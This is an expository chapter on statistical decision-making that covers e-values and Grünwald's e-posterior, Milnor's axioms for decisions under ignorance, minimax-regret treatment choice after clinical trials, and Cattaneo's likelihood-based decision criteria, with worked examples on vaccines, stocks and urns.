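A company finds a fifteen-year-old study in which a drug passed a test at a significance level of 5%. The drug was too expensive to produce then, but costs have fallen, and the company would now go ahead if the drug had passed at 1%. The study's p-value was below 0.01. In *Beyond Neyman-Pearson*, the statistician Peter Grünwald uses a case like this to show that the theory of tests limits errors only at the level the researchers chose in advance, so it gives the company no guarantee for acting on the smaller p-value. Chugg, Lardy and colleagues (2025), in *On admissibility in post-hoc hypothesis testing*, describe a researcher who rejects at whatever level the p-value reaches, up to 0.10. This researcher rejects 10% of true hypotheses but will report a level of 1% or 5% in many of the papers.

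Grünwald's remedy is to report an e-value instead.

### E-values as bets

An e-value for a hypothesis B is a nonnegative number, calculated from the data, whose expected value is at most 1 if B is true. If B is composite, this bound must hold under every simple hypothesis it contains.

The likelihood ratio of a simple hypothesis A to a simple hypothesis B is an e-value for B. To find its expected value if B is true, one multiplies the ratio for each result x by the probability of x under B and adds up:

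sum over x of P(x|B) × P(x|A)/P(x|B) = sum over x of P(x|A) = 1.

The sum is less than 1 if some results are possible under A but not under B. In the medical test, the e-value for "healthy" is 19 after a positive result and 1/19 after a negative one. A healthy person gets these results with probabilities 0.05 and 0.95, so the expected value is 0.95 + 0.05 = 1.

Glenn Shafer treats an e-value as the payout of a bet. A gambler pays $1 for a ticket that returns the e-value in dollars. If B is true, the ticket is worth at most $1 on average, so a large payout is evidence against B. The gambler can spend the whole payout on a ticket for the next study and decide after each study whether to go on. Reinvesting in this way multiplies the e-values. The product is still an e-value because, if B is true, no ticket in the series is worth more than its price on average.

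Since payouts are never negative, large ones must be rare. If a ticket paid $20 or more with a probability above 5%, those cases alone would push the average above $1. In general, if B is true, the probability that an e-value reaches 1/α is at most α, by Markov's inequality. Rejecting B when this happens is therefore a test with a significance level of α. Lindley's limit on how often data favour a false hypothesis by a factor of k is the special case for likelihood ratios.

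The definition also excludes some hypotheses made to fit the data. If the deck is normal, the likelihood ratio for the trick deck Clara named in advance is 52 with probability 1/52 and 0 otherwise, so its average is 1. Dan's ratio is always 52, so it is not an e-value. He could get an e-value by averaging the ratios for all 52 trick decks with equal weights, but it would be 1 whatever the card, so it would be no evidence against a normal deck.

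### Settling the losses after the data

Let L(a) be the loss of act a if B is true. Before seeing the data, the chooser picks an e-value for B and a limit ℓ on the expected loss if B is true. The chooser then

1. calculates the e-value, e, from the data;
2. lists the acts now available and their losses;
3. takes the most drastic act for which L(a) ≤ ℓ × e.

The most drastic act is the one with the largest loss if B is true. Grünwald first removes any act that is worse than another whether B is true or false, so the more drastic of any two remaining acts has the smaller loss if B is false.

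The loss is never more than ℓ × e. If B is true, e has an expected value of at most 1, so the expected loss is at most ℓ. This limit holds however the list in step 2 was chosen, even if an adversary chose it after studying the data.

Under the corresponding rule for p-values, the chooser takes the most drastic act for which L(a) ≤ ℓ/p. This is safe if there is only one drastic act and its loss doesn't depend on the data. If that loss is 20ℓ, the chooser takes the act when p is at most 0.05, so the expected loss is at most 0.05 × 20ℓ = ℓ. With more acts the rule can fail, because 1/p has an infinite expected value. If B is true and the data are continuous, p is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. It has a 1/2 chance of falling between 1/2 and 1, where 1/p is at least 1, and a 1/4 chance of falling between 1/4 and 1/2, where 1/p is at least 2. Each of these ranges adds at least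 1/2 to the expected value of 1/p, and so does each further halving, so the sum has no upper limit.

Grünwald also proves a converse. Suppose a rule keeps the expected loss to at most 1 unit however the list is chosen. For each possible set of data, take the largest loss the rule could incur on any list. If B is true, this largest loss has an expected value of at most 1, so it is an e-value. As Ramdas and Wang (2024) put it in *Hypothesis Testing with E-values*, anyone who wants this kind of guarantee with more than two acts, or with losses that depend on the data, must use thresholds on e-values.

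### A vaccine trial with four possible acts

Grünwald's main example has four acts: vaccinate nobody, everyone over 60, everyone over 40, or the whole population. One unit of loss is the loss from vaccinating nobody if the vaccine works. If the vaccine is useless, the losses from these acts are 0, 20, 100 and 500 units. The limit ℓ is 1 unit.

Suppose, for example, that a trial has two groups of equal size, one vaccinated, and ends after 20 infections. If the vaccine is useless, each infected person is equally likely to come from either group. If it prevents 80% of infections, the probability that an infected person was vaccinated is 1/6. Each infection in the vaccinated group therefore multiplies the e-value by 1/3, and each infection in the other group multiplies it by 5/3.

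| Vaccinated people among the 20 infected | e-value | Act under the e-value rule | p-value | Act under the p-value rule |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 6 | 1.8 | Nobody | 0.058 | Nobody |
| 5 | 8.8 | Nobody | 0.021 | Over 60 |
| 4 | 44 | Over 60 | 0.006 | Over 40 |
| 3 | 219 | Over 40 | 0.0013 | Everyone |
| 2 | 1,094 | Everyone | 0.0002 | Everyone |

If the vaccine is useless, the expected loss is 0.30 under the e-value rule and 1.40 under the p-value rule. The p-value rule therefore breaks the limit, even though all the losses were known in advance. Grünwald calculates an expected loss of 2.6 for a p-value that can take any value between 0 and 1. The difference between the rules grows if officials can design a programme to suit the result. If the programme's loss always equals the most the rule allows, the expected loss is exactly 1 under the e-value rule and about 8 under the p-value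 rule. Larger trials would raise the expected loss under the p-value rule indefinitely.

P-values do give a weaker guarantee for decisions made after the fact, which limits how often large losses occur but not the average loss. Koning (2026), in *Axioms for validity*, points out that under the p-value rule, a loss of ℓ/α or more has probability at most α, for every α. In the vaccine case, a useless vaccine leads to a loss of 100 or more at most 1% of the time.

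Koning argues for limiting the average on the grounds that choosing at random between procedures that each break a guarantee should not produce one that satisfies it. P-values violate this condition. For example, one p-value might always fall below 0.01 or above 0.51, and another always between 0.01 and 0.51, each spread evenly over its range if the hypothesis is true. The first falls below 0.01 twice as often as it should, and the second has an 8% chance of falling below 0.05. Yet tossing a fair coin to decide which one to report gives a valid p-value. This can't happen with averages, because mixing two numbers whose expected values are above 1 gives another such number. But the condition removes only part of the difficulty, because a coin toss between a number with an expected value of 1.5 and one with 0.5 still gives a valid e-value, even though anyone who sees the coin land knows which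 one they have.

### The e-posterior

The vaccine rule protects against loss under one hypothesis. In *The E-Posterior*, Grünwald (2023) extends this protection to a list of hypotheses by choosing an e-value S(H) for each hypothesis H. The e-posterior of H is 1/S(H), so a small e-posterior means strong evidence against H. E-posteriors are not probabilities, since they can exceed 1 and don't have to add up to 1.

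One divides an act's loss under each hypothesis H by S(H) and takes the largest result as the act's risk bound. One then chooses the act with the lowest bound, which is a minimax choice with the losses adjusted for the evidence. Whichever hypothesis is true, the actual loss divided by the reported bound has an expected value of at most 1, because the bound is at least the loss divided by S(H) for the true H, so the ratio is at most S(H).

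The promise lets people raise the stakes when the evidence is strong. Suppose policy makers multiply all the losses by a factor they choose after seeing the data. If the factor times the bound never exceeds ℓ, the expected loss is at most ℓ under every hypothesis. The person who sets ℓ doesn't need to know how they choose the factor. *Certified Decisions* (Andrews and Chen, 2025) similarly pairs each decision with a certificate of its performance, which cautious decision makers can use without statistical training.

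But the expected loss given the data can exceed the bound. Suppose that in the medical test, treating a healthy patient has a loss of 1, missing the disease has a loss of 10, and the two likelihood ratios serve as e-values. After a positive result, the e-posterior is 1/19 for "healthy" and 19 for "sick". The bound is 1/19, or 0.053, for treating and 190 for not treating, so the doctor treats. Yet because the disease is so rare, the average loss among treated patients is about 0.998. The guarantee still holds. A healthy person has a 5% chance of a positive result, which leads to a loss 19 times the bound, and otherwise loses nothing, so the ratio of loss to bound averages 0.95. Grünwald accepts this limitation and calls his approach "quasi-conditional", because the act depends on the data but the guarantee is an average over all the data that might have occurred.

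A Bayesian with the right prior can do better. Chugg and colleagues show that minimising posterior expected loss remains the best policy even if someone chooses the losses after seeing the data. But a prior chosen for convenience can make the expected loss misleading. Suppose a statistician with a flat prior estimates a mean from n measurements with a standard deviation of 1, and the loss is n times the squared error. The statistician expects a loss of 1 whatever the data. Yet someone who knows the true mean could make the actual loss as large as they like by stopping the measurements when the estimate is far enough off. Grünwald's bound rules out such a discrepancy, provided the e-values allow for flexible stopping.

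### What takes the place of the prior

A chooser who always does nothing satisfies the limit on expected loss if B is true. The vaccine rule does not limit the loss if the vaccine works. Grünwald follows Neyman and Pearson in first limiting one kind of loss and then looking for rules that do well on the other.

Much therefore depends on ℓ. With two acts, the rule acts on A when the likelihood ratio reaches f/ℓ, where f is again the loss from a false alarm. The threshold that minimises expected loss is (f/m) × P(B)/P(A), where m is the loss from a miss, so the two thresholds are equal if the prior odds against A are m/ℓ. Grünwald suggests setting ℓ to the loss from failing to act when one should, which is m. The chooser then acts like a Bayesian who starts with even odds.

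In the medical case, this suggestion gives a limit of 10 and a threshold of 0.1, so the doctor treats everyone who tests positive. The guarantee that healthy people lose at most 10 on average is true but useless, since treating all of them would cause a loss of only 1 each. A doctor who wanted to match the actual odds of 9,999 to 1 would need a limit of about 0.001, and would have to know how rare the disease is to choose it. Grünwald could reply that the guarantee holds even if the limit is badly chosen. A doctor who sets the limit ℓ at 0.01 can promise healthy patients an expected loss of at most 0.01 without knowing anything about the rest of the population.

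Choosing between acts with the e-posterior does not require ℓ, but the resulting rule can imply a prior that changes with the losses. With likelihood ratios as e-values, the rule is to act on A when the ratio reaches the square root of f/m. This corresponds to prior odds against disease of about 3 to 1 if a miss is 10 times as bad as a false alarm, and about 32 to 1 if it is 1,000 times as bad. Using a single threshold for every problem has the same fault. A different set of e-values, which replaces the rival's likelihood with a weighted average of the likelihoods, avoids this fault. The threshold is then f/m, which corresponds to even prior odds in every problem.

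The guarantee also requires more data. In one of Grünwald's examples, a 95% interval for a mean is about 1.4 times as wide with e-values as with the standard method. To have an 80% chance of detecting an effect, a researcher needs about 1.75 times as many observations, though stopping early when the evidence is strong reduces the difference. A researcher can also convert a p-value into an e-value, for instance with the formula 1/√p − 1, but this takes about three times as many observations. With 3 vaccinated people among the 20 infected, the formula gives an e-value of 27, which is enough to justify vaccinating only the over-60s.

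That result depends heavily on the choice of e-value. The e-value of 219 came from comparing a useless vaccine with one that prevents 80% of infections. If the researchers had used a vaccine that prevents 50% as the alternative, the same data would have given an e-value of 39, and they would have vaccinated only the over-60s. They could also average the two e-values. With equal weights they get 129 and vaccinate everyone over 40, but with a weight of 10% on the more effective vaccine they get 57 and vaccinate only the over-60s. Another valid e-value is 20 if the p-value is at most 0.05 and 0 otherwise. This reproduces the standard test at the 5% level, but the researchers could never use it to justify more than vaccinating the over-60s, however strong the data.

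The weights on 80% and 50% work like a prior over the ways the vaccine could be effective. Ramdas and Wang describe a principled way to choose an e-value, which is to maximise the expected logarithm of the payout if the rival hypothesis is true. This "log-optimal" e-value is unique even if the hypothesis tested is composite, but finding it requires specifying the rival first. Grünwald calls the choice of e-values for practical use perhaps the main open question about the e-posterior.

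His defence is that a bad choice makes the bounds "loose rather than wrong". The weights differ from a Bayesian prior in this respect. Researchers who expect the vaccine to prevent 50% of infections when it actually prevents 80% will tend to get smaller e-values and vaccinate fewer people than they could have, but their limit on the loss from a useless vaccine still holds. But they must choose the weights before they see the data. If they wait and pick whichever rival gives the largest e-value, they are in Dan's position and the limit no longer holds.

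## Choosing when nothing is known about the hypotheses

If the data are equally probable under every hypothesis, all the likelihood ratios are 1. The comparative rule then doesn't single out a hypothesis to act on, and the threshold rule gives its default, which someone has to choose. Several older rules select an act from the table of results, without evidence or probabilities. They also apply to whole plans for using data, so they can be used to compare a comparative rule with a threshold rule without assuming a prior.

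### Four rules that disagree

Denœux (2018), in *Decision-Making with Belief Functions*, describes an investor choosing between stocks whose payoffs depend on which of three economic scenarios occurs. Higher numbers are better:

| | Scenario 1 | Scenario 2 | Scenario 3 | Worst | Hurwicz score | Largest regret | Average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Stock W | 37 | 25 | 23 | **23** | 31.4 | 71 | 28.3 |
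| Stock X | 49 | 70 | 2 | 2 | 42.8 | **26** | 40.3 |
| Stock Y | 4 | 96 | 1 | 1 | **58.0** | 45 | 33.7 |
| Stock Z | 22 | 76 | 25 | 22 | 54.4 | 27 | **41.0** |

Abraham Wald proposed *maximin*, the rule of choosing the act whose worst result is best. It is the same as minimax when the entries are losses. Under this rule, the investor buys W, which never pays less than 23.

The economist Leonid Hurwicz suggested in 1951 scoring an act by giving some weight to its best result and the remaining weight to its worst. The scores in the table use a weight of 0.6 on the best result and 0.4 on the worst, so the investor buys Y. The investor buys Z instead if the weight on the best result is between 0.025 and about 0.51, and W if it is below 0.025.

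Leonard Savage's *minimax regret* rule, also from 1951, selects the act with the smallest maximum regret, where regret is how far an act's payoff falls short of the best available in the same scenario. W has a regret of 71 in scenario 2, where the best stock pays 96. X's regret is never more than 26, so the investor buys X. *Laplace's rule* applies the principle of indifference, giving each scenario a probability of 1/3, and the investor buys Z.

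Each of the four stocks is therefore the right choice under one of the rules, and the table does not show which rule to use.

### Milnor's axioms

The mathematician John Milnor compared the rules by the general conditions they satisfy. Milnor (1951), in *Games Against Nature*, first circulated this work as a research memorandum, and the published version followed in 1954. These are the most important of his axioms:

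| Axiom | Requirement | Violated by |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ordering | Within a table, one can compare every pair of acts, and the comparisons are transitive | None of the four |
| Symmetry | The labels of acts and states make no difference | None of the four |
| Domination | An act that is better in every state is preferred | None of the four |
| Row adjunction | Adding an act doesn't change how the others compare | Minimax regret |
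| Column linearity | Adding the same amount to every result in one state makes no difference | Maximin, Hurwicz |
| Column duplication | Splitting a state into two with identical results makes no difference | Laplace |
| Convexity | Tossing a coin between two equally good acts is at least as good as either | Hurwicz |

Maximin violates column linearity. Suppose the government will pay the investor 30 in scenario 3, whichever stock they hold. The worst result for W rises to 25 and the worst result for X rises to 32, so the investor switches from W to X even though the payment is the same for both.

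Hurwicz's rule violates convexity whenever it gives the best result some weight. The act (0, 0, 1) pays 0 in the first two states and 1 in the third. If the best result has weight 0.6, (0, 0, 1) and (0, 1, 0) both score 0.6. A fair coin toss between them pays (0, ½, ½) on average, so it scores only 0.3.

Milnor also proved that certain sets of axioms each leave only one rule. Maskin (1979) restates these theorems in *Decision-Making under Ignorance with Implications for Social Choice*. Only Laplace's rule satisfies ordering, symmetry, domination, row adjunction and column linearity together. Replacing column linearity with column duplication, convexity and a continuity condition leaves only maximin.

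No rule can satisfy all the axioms. Two acts from *Decisions under Ignorance and the Individuation of States of Nature* (Gustafsson, 2022) are enough to show the conflict. One yields (8, 2) and the other yields (1, 7).

1. By symmetry, (1, 7) is as good as (7, 1). Since (8, 2) is better than (7, 1) in both states, (8, 2) is preferred to (1, 7).
2. Now split the second state in two. The acts become (8, 2, 2) and (1, 7, 7), and by column duplication the first is still preferred.
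3. Compare (8, 2, 2) with (4, 6, 2). Subtracting 4 from the first column and 2 from each of the others leaves (4, 0, 0) and (0, 4, 0), which are equally good by symmetry. By column linearity, the original pair are equally good too. The same method shows that (4, 6, 2) is as good as (0, 6, 6).
4. But (1, 7, 7) is better than (0, 6, 6) in every state, so it is preferred to (8, 2, 2), which contradicts step 2.

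Row adjunction is needed throughout, because it allows one to bring in acts such as (7, 1) without disturbing the original comparison.

People disagree about which axiom to give up. TU Delft's *Games Against Nature* (2010), a set of lecture slides for policy analysts, treats row adjunction as particularly important and column duplication as unimportant, and so favours Laplace's rule. Someone who takes ignorance seriously will find it hard to accept that column duplication is unimportant, because the number of states often depends only on how one describes them.

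Milnor's axiomatic case for maximin depends on symmetry, the only one of the axioms that compares results across states. Puppe and Schlag (2006), in *Choice under Complete Uncertainty when Outcome Spaces are State Dependent*, consider a firm for which every possible payoff in a recession is lower than every possible payoff in a boom. Suppose one act pays 0 in a recession and 20 in a boom, and another pays 1 and 10. Maximin selects the second act, giving up 10 in a boom to gain 1 in a recession. Puppe and Schlag show that Milnor's axioms do not require this choice, because symmetry has no force when no payoff is possible in both states. A rule that ignores the recession and maximises the worst result among booms satisfies the same axioms. To single out maximin, Puppe and Schlag need overlapping payoff ranges and an additional independence axiom.

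### If splitting a state makes no difference

Laplace's rule fails in the stock example if someone divides scenario 1 into "scenario 1, with life on Mars" and "scenario 1, without life on Mars". The rule then assigns a probability of 1/4 to each of the four states. The average rises to 42.5 for X and falls to 36.25 for Z, so the investor switches to X. If the investor then learns that there is no life on Mars, they switch back. Denœux concludes that Laplace's rule is unsuitable for decisions under ignorance.

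Acting on the hypothesis with the highest likelihood avoids this fault. If a hypothesis is divided by whether there is life on Mars, and that has no bearing on the data, both halves have the same likelihood as the whole, so the choice of act doesn't change. But when there is no evidence, requiring that splits make no difference greatly restricts the possible decision rules. Arrow and Hurwicz (1972), in *An optimality criterion for decision-making under ignorance*, proved that if one also accepts ordering, symmetry, row adjunction and a weak form of domination, only the best and worst results of each act can affect the choice.

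*Hurwicz's Criterion of Realism and decision-making under massive uncertainty* (2020) gives a simplified proof. With two states, (0, 1) and (1, 0) are equally good by symmetry. Splitting the second state turns them into (0, 1, 1) and (1, 0, 0), which must still be equally good. By symmetry again, (1, 0, 0) is as good as (0, 0, 1). So (0, 0, 1) is as good as (0, 1, 1), even though their middle results differ. Any act (0, x, 1) with x between 0 and 1 is at least as good as (0, 0, 1) and at most as good as (0, 1, 1), so it is equally good too.

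The same reasoning applies to any number of states. An act that pays 100 in 999 states and nothing in the remaining one is no better than an act that pays 100 in one state and nothing in the other 999. This conclusion is tolerable if the 999 states might be a single possibility divided up, as with life on Mars, but hard to believe if they are 999 different things that could happen.

Gustafsson uses the proof to object to the axioms. The act (0, 1, 1) is never worse than (0, 0, 1) and is better in one state, so it dominates, and a coherent chooser should prefer it. The other axioms make the two acts equally good, so no rule can satisfy them and also respect this stricter form of dominance. Maximin, Hurwicz's rule and minimax regret all violate it. Gustafsson concludes that sensitivity to how states are divided can't be a decisive objection to Laplace's rule, because every plausible rule must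 share that sensitivity.

One way to repair maximin is to delete dominated acts before applying it. The chooser then prefers (0, 1, 1) to (0, 0, 1) but still regards each as equal to (1, 0, 0), which violates transitivity. Another repair, leximin, compares the second-worst results when the worst are equal, and so on up the list. It respects dominance, but splitting a state can again change the choice. *A Generalised Hurwicz Criterion* (2020) suggests weighted averages that take account of the middle results. If every rank has a positive weight, these averages also respect dominance, but splitting a state can still change the choice.

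A better fix would be a principled way to divide states. Gustafsson considers counting two states as distinct only if some possible act has different results in them. This rule would merge the two Mars scenarios if nobody could ever bet on Martian life. But people can bet on nearly anything, so he expects the rule to produce a huge number of states.

Maskin questions an assumption that these theorems share. Milnor measured payoffs on a scale derived from choices between lotteries, and Maskin finds it "perhaps a bit odd" to rely on probabilistic axioms in a theory that rejects probabilities. Averages and regrets have no meaning if one knows only how the results rank. Maskin shows that, given strict dominance and a few further conditions, the only rules left are leximin and its optimistic counterpart, which compares the best results first.

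### How a new option reverses a preference

Splitting states does not affect minimax regret, and the rule takes account of results that are neither the best nor the worst. Its weakness is that an act's regret depends on which other acts are available.

Suppose a broker offers the investor a fifth stock that pays 100 in scenario 2 and nothing in the other two. The highest payoff in scenario 2 rises from 96 to 100, so the largest regret for X rises from 26 to 30. The largest regret for Z is still 27, because it occurs in scenario 1. The investor therefore switches from X to Z, even though they would never buy the new stock, whose largest regret is 49.

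X and Z pay what they did before the new stock was added. A defender of the rule can say that the new stock shows how much there was to gain in scenario 2, so holding X means missing more, but this explains the feeling of regret and not the change of plan. Puppe and Schlag note that the rule does satisfy a weaker axiom, under which a new act can't change the comparison if in every state some existing act is at least as good as the new one.

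The dependence on other options can also produce a cycle. *Minimax decision rules for planning under uncertainty* (2022) describes three options that form one when the chooser takes them two at a time, and these payoffs have the same effect:

| | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Act x | 0 | 1 | 3 |
| Act y | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| Act z | 1 | 3 | 0 |

In a choice between x and y, the regret of x is 3 in state 1 and that of y is at most 2, so the chooser takes y. By the same calculation, they take z over y and x over z. A chooser who considers each offer separately would pay a small fee for each of the three exchanges and end up with their original option, like the academic who traded contracts with the dean.

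The same paper shows that minimax regret sometimes selects an act that does not have the highest expected payoff under any probabilities. For example, suppose three acts have payoffs (10, 0), (0, 10) and (4, 4) in two possible states. The third has the smallest maximum regret, 6, but its expected payoff is always 4, while at least one of the other two has an expected payoff of 5 or more whatever the probabilities. This problem disappears if the chooser can randomize. Tossing a coin between the first two acts gives an expected payoff of 5 in both states and a maximum regret of 5, and either act is a best choice if the states are equally probable.

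### Choosing a treatment after a trial

In 2004 the economist Charles Manski applied minimax regret to a decision that uses evidence from a trial. The trial gives one group of patients an old treatment and another group a new one, and doctors must then decide which treatment to use. They could use whichever treatment had the better average result, which economists call the empirical success rule. Or they could keep the old treatment unless the new one is significantly better at the 5% level.

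The first policy is a comparative rule. The doctors act as if the difference between the treatments equals the difference in the trial, which is the best supported hypothesis. The second policy is a threshold rule. If errors are normally distributed, its threshold is reached when the evidence favors the best supported difference over no difference by Pratt's factor of 3.87.

Maximin is useless here. If doctors already know how well the old treatment works, they can guarantee that result by always using it. Any plan that sometimes leads them to adopt the new treatment does worse on average if the new treatment is worse. So maximin requires them to keep the old treatment, however large the trial and however good its results.

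Regret gives a more useful comparison. The regret of a plan is the probability that it leads to the worse treatment, multiplied by how much worse that treatment is (*Systemic Methodological Dysfunction in Statistical Research for Clinical Decisions*, 2026). Regret is small when the treatments are nearly equal, because mistakes do little harm even though they are common, and when the treatments are very different, because mistakes almost never happen even though they would do great harm. It is largest somewhere in between.

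Suppose each group has 100 patients, who are either cured or not. The difference in cure rates then has a standard error of up to 7.1 percentage points. Using a normal approximation, the largest regrets, in cures lost per 100 patients, are:

| | If the new treatment is better | If the new treatment is worse |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Use the treatment with the better average | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| Adopt the new one only if significant at 5% | 5.9 | 0.06 |

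The better-average rule does worst when the true difference between the treatments is 5.3 points, in which case doctors choose the wrong treatment 23% of the time. The test does worst when the new treatment cures 10.3 points more patients, an improvement it fails to detect 57% of the time. The better-average rule's maximum regret is therefore about a fifth of the test's.

In 2009, Jörg Stoye worked out exact minimax regret rules for small trials. When the groups are equal in size and patients are either cured or not, the better-average rule is optimal, with a coin toss to settle ties. With some other designs, the best rule for a small trial can be quite different. *How Much to Experiment?* (2026) proves that the better-average rule is also exactly optimal when the trial has equal groups and normally distributed results, and the number of patients to be treated is finite.

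Stoye also found that minimax regret can end up ignoring the data. Suppose doctors want a separate decision for patients of each age and assume nothing about how the effects at different ages are related. Minimax regret then requires them to ignore what happened to 50-year-olds when they treat 51-year-olds. If they divide patients finely enough, most groups contain no one from the trial, so the data don't affect how those groups are treated. Doctors would normally assume that patients of similar ages respond similarly, but they would have to add that assumption to the rule themselves.

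### What would justify a 5% test

The 5% test very rarely leads doctors to adopt an inferior new treatment, so it would be the better policy if adopting an inferior treatment were much worse than rejecting a superior one. Aleksey Tetenov calculated in 2012 that the test's maximum regret is 102 times as large when the new treatment is better as when it is worse. For the test to minimise the maximum weighted regret, doctors would therefore have to count a death from adopting an inferior treatment as heavily as 102 deaths from rejecting a superior one. For a 1% test, the ratio would have to be nearly 1,000.

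These ratios would be much lower if one counted mistakes without considering their size. A 5% test wrongly adopts a treatment at most 5% of the time and wrongly rejects one up to 95% of the time, so a ratio of 19 would be enough. The ratio is higher for regret because the test rejects some treatments with large benefits, whereas the inferior treatments it adopts are mostly only slightly inferior.

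Some caution about new treatments is reasonable, because they may have side effects that appear only after years and because changing a treatment costs money. But these drawbacks could be included directly in the payoffs, and it would be surprising if they always amounted to a factor of 102.

The choice between the rules also affects how large a trial should be. Researchers usually choose a size that gives a significance test a good chance of detecting a specified difference. Manski and Tetenov proposed in 2016 that the trial should instead be large enough to keep the maximum regret below a chosen limit. For a limit of 1 cure per 100 patients, the better-average rule needs about 145 patients in each group. The 5% test needs about 3,500, because its maximum regret is 4.9 times as large at the same sample size, and halving the regret takes four times as many patients.

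Manski and Tetenov later reconsidered a melanoma trial that compared surgical removal of the lymph nodes with observation. Its investigators had used the conventional sample-size calculation and assigned 971 patients to surgery and 968 to observation. They concluded that 244 in each group would have been enough for a nearly optimal choice of treatment. A smaller trial costs less and finishes sooner, but it is also less likely to reveal rare side effects.

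### Hedging, medians and rules without a formula

Like the comparative rule, the better-average rule can change abruptly. If a treatment has 100 successes and 99 failures, doctors give it to everyone, but one different result could lead them to give it to no one. *Treatment Choice with Nonlinear Regret* (2022) penalises large regrets more heavily by squaring the regret before averaging over possible trials. The best plan is then to divide future patients between the treatments. About 54% would receive the treatment after 100 successes and 99 failures, and about 98% would receive it after a result just significant at the 5% level.

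By this measure, the better-average rule needs about 1.4 times as many patients as the optimal rule to do equally well in the worst case, because it never hedges. The 5% test needs about 12 times as many.

Results also depend on what doctors want to improve. *Minimax regret treatment rules with finite samples* (2026) considers decisions based on a quantile, such as the median, instead of the average. Suppose outcomes lie between 0 and 1 and the median under the old treatment is known to be 0.5. The maximum regret is then 0.5 whether doctors follow the better-result rule, always use the new treatment, never use it, or use it half the time. A trial doesn't help in the worst case because a tiny change in probabilities can move the median a long way. If 51% of patients score 1 and the rest score 0, the median is 1, but it drops to 0 if only 49% score 1. A trial would have to be very large to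 tell these cases apart.

Many designs have no formula for the best rule. *On the numerical approximation of minimax regret rules via fictitious play* (2025) approximates it by simulating a game between the decision maker and an imaginary opponent called Nature, who chooses how well the treatments work in order to maximize the regret. In each round, each player makes the best reply to the other's past choices. Over many rounds, the decision maker's average strategy approaches a minimax regret rule.

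### When the worst case is incredible

Nature's strategy in this game is a probability distribution over states, which statisticians call a least favourable prior. *Dynamically Consistent Statistical Decisions* (2026) notes that when the game has an equilibrium, both the minimax rule and the minimax regret rule minimise expected loss for such a prior. So a doctor who uses either rule acts like a Bayesian whose prior is Nature's strategy.

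The least favourable prior for the better-average rule gives a probability of one half to each of two opposite effects. In the trial with 100 patients per group, these are 5.3 points in favour of the new treatment and 5.3 points against it. With 10,000 patients per group, they are 0.53 points. No one's opinion of a drug should depend in this way on how many people will take part in its trial. Minimax regret does not require anyone to believe the prior, which only helps to find the rule, but the rule is still designed for a case that may be very improbable.

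In the medical example, the resulting losses are large. If leaving a sick person untreated does 10 units of harm, then under minimax regret the doctor treats everyone who tests positive and a randomly chosen 31% of those who test negative. The expected loss is 0.345 for both sick and healthy patients, and no policy can guarantee a lower one. This policy would suit a population in which 66% of people have the disease. If only one in 10,000 has it, the policy does about 345,000 units of harm per million people, compared with 1,000 for treating nobody.

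A prior can also reverse the comparison between the better-average rule and the 5% test. Suppose nine out of ten new treatments of some kind have a cure rate 5 percentage points below the old treatment's, and the rest have one 5 points above it. With 100 patients in each group, the average regret is 1.2 cures per 100 patients for the better-average rule, 0.45 for the 5% test and 0.5 for never adopting a new treatment. A Bayesian with this prior would use a test at about the 6% level. So doctors may require significance because they expect most new treatments to do worse, without thinking that one kind of error is 102 times as bad as the other.

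Economists who favour minimax regret generally accept that decision-makers should use a credible prior when there is one. Their case is strongest when doctors, regulators and drug companies can't agree on a prior and want to limit the damage whoever is right. Even then, the parties often know enough to exclude the worst case. If everyone agrees that at most one patient in 1,000 has the disease, treating nobody has an expected loss of at most 0.01 per patient, while treating those who test positive has an expected loss of at least 0.05. The doctor can then decide to treat nobody without settling on a single prior, but this decision relies on a set of priors rather than complete ignorance.

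## Decision theories built on the likelihood function

Minimax regret often guards against a worst case that nobody believes, while the comparative rule ignores every hypothesis except the best supported one. One compromise considers every hypothesis but gives its losses less weight the worse it fits the data. The statistician Marco Cattaneo has developed a general decision theory from this idea.

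Cattaneo (2015), in *The likelihood approach to statistical decision problems*, illustrates it with an urn of 100 balls, of which 50, 99 or 100 are black. Someone draws three balls, all of them black, and must then declare "50" or "not 50":

| Black balls in the urn | Relative likelihood | Loss from "50" | Loss from "not 50" |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 50 | 0.12 | 0 | 15 |
| 99 | 0.97 | 1 | 0 |
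| 100 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

A follower of the comparative rule says "not 50", because the hypothesis of 100 black balls fits the data best. Cattaneo calls this too optimistic. Three draws are weak evidence against 50, and the loss is large if 50 is true.

### Three ways to score an act

L(a, H) is the loss of act a under hypothesis H, and R(H) is the relative likelihood of H. Cattaneo (2013) considers three ways to score an act in *Likelihood decision functions*. The chooser picks one and takes the act with the lowest score.

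1. The *maximum likelihood* score is L(a, H*), where H* is the best supported hypothesis. This is the comparative rule.
2. The *region* score is the largest L(a, H) among the hypotheses for which R(H) exceeds a fixed number β between 0 and 1.
3. The *weighted-loss* score is the largest value of L(a, H) × R(H)^α over all the hypotheses, where α is a fixed positive number, usually 1.

Investors use the first score when they estimate the parameters of a portfolio model by maximum likelihood and then buy the portfolio that would be best if the estimates were exact.

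In the urn example, with α at 1, "50" has a weighted-loss score of 1 and "not 50" has a score of 15 × 0.12 = 1.8, so the chooser says "50". If a fourth ball is also black, the relative likelihood of 50 falls to 0.06, which lowers the score of "not 50" to 0.9, and the chooser switches to "not 50". Someone who used minimax without the weights would keep saying "50" until a 51st black ball proved it false.

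Under the region rule, the answer after three balls depends on β. The region still includes 50 when β is 0.1, so the chooser says "50", but it excludes 50 when β is 0.2, and the chooser says "not 50". The exponent α similarly affects the weighted-loss rule, which is close to minimax when α is very small and close to the comparative rule when α is very large. Cattaneo supports setting α at 1 by analogy with Bayesian decisions. A Bayesian multiplies each loss by the likelihood and averages the products over the prior, while the weighted-loss rule takes the largest product.

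The weighted-loss rule makes an incomplete list of hypotheses less of a problem. If the chosen act has a score of 1, adding a hypothesis with a relative likelihood of 0.001 can't change the choice unless the act's loss under it is above 1,000. But this only helps when the added hypothesis fits the data badly. A hypothesis tailored to the data fits perfectly, so adding it can change the choice even if the loss under it is much smaller.

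### Cattaneo's conditions

Cattaneo counts a way of scoring acts as a likelihood decision criterion if it meets three conditions:

1. *Monotonicity.* If one act never has a higher loss than another, it doesn't have a higher score.
2. *Invariance.* Relabelling the hypotheses makes no difference, as long as each keeps its losses and its relative likelihood.
3. *Consistency.* Suppose an act has a loss of c under every hypothesis in some set and a different constant loss under all the others. As the relative likelihoods of the others shrink to zero, the act's score approaches c.

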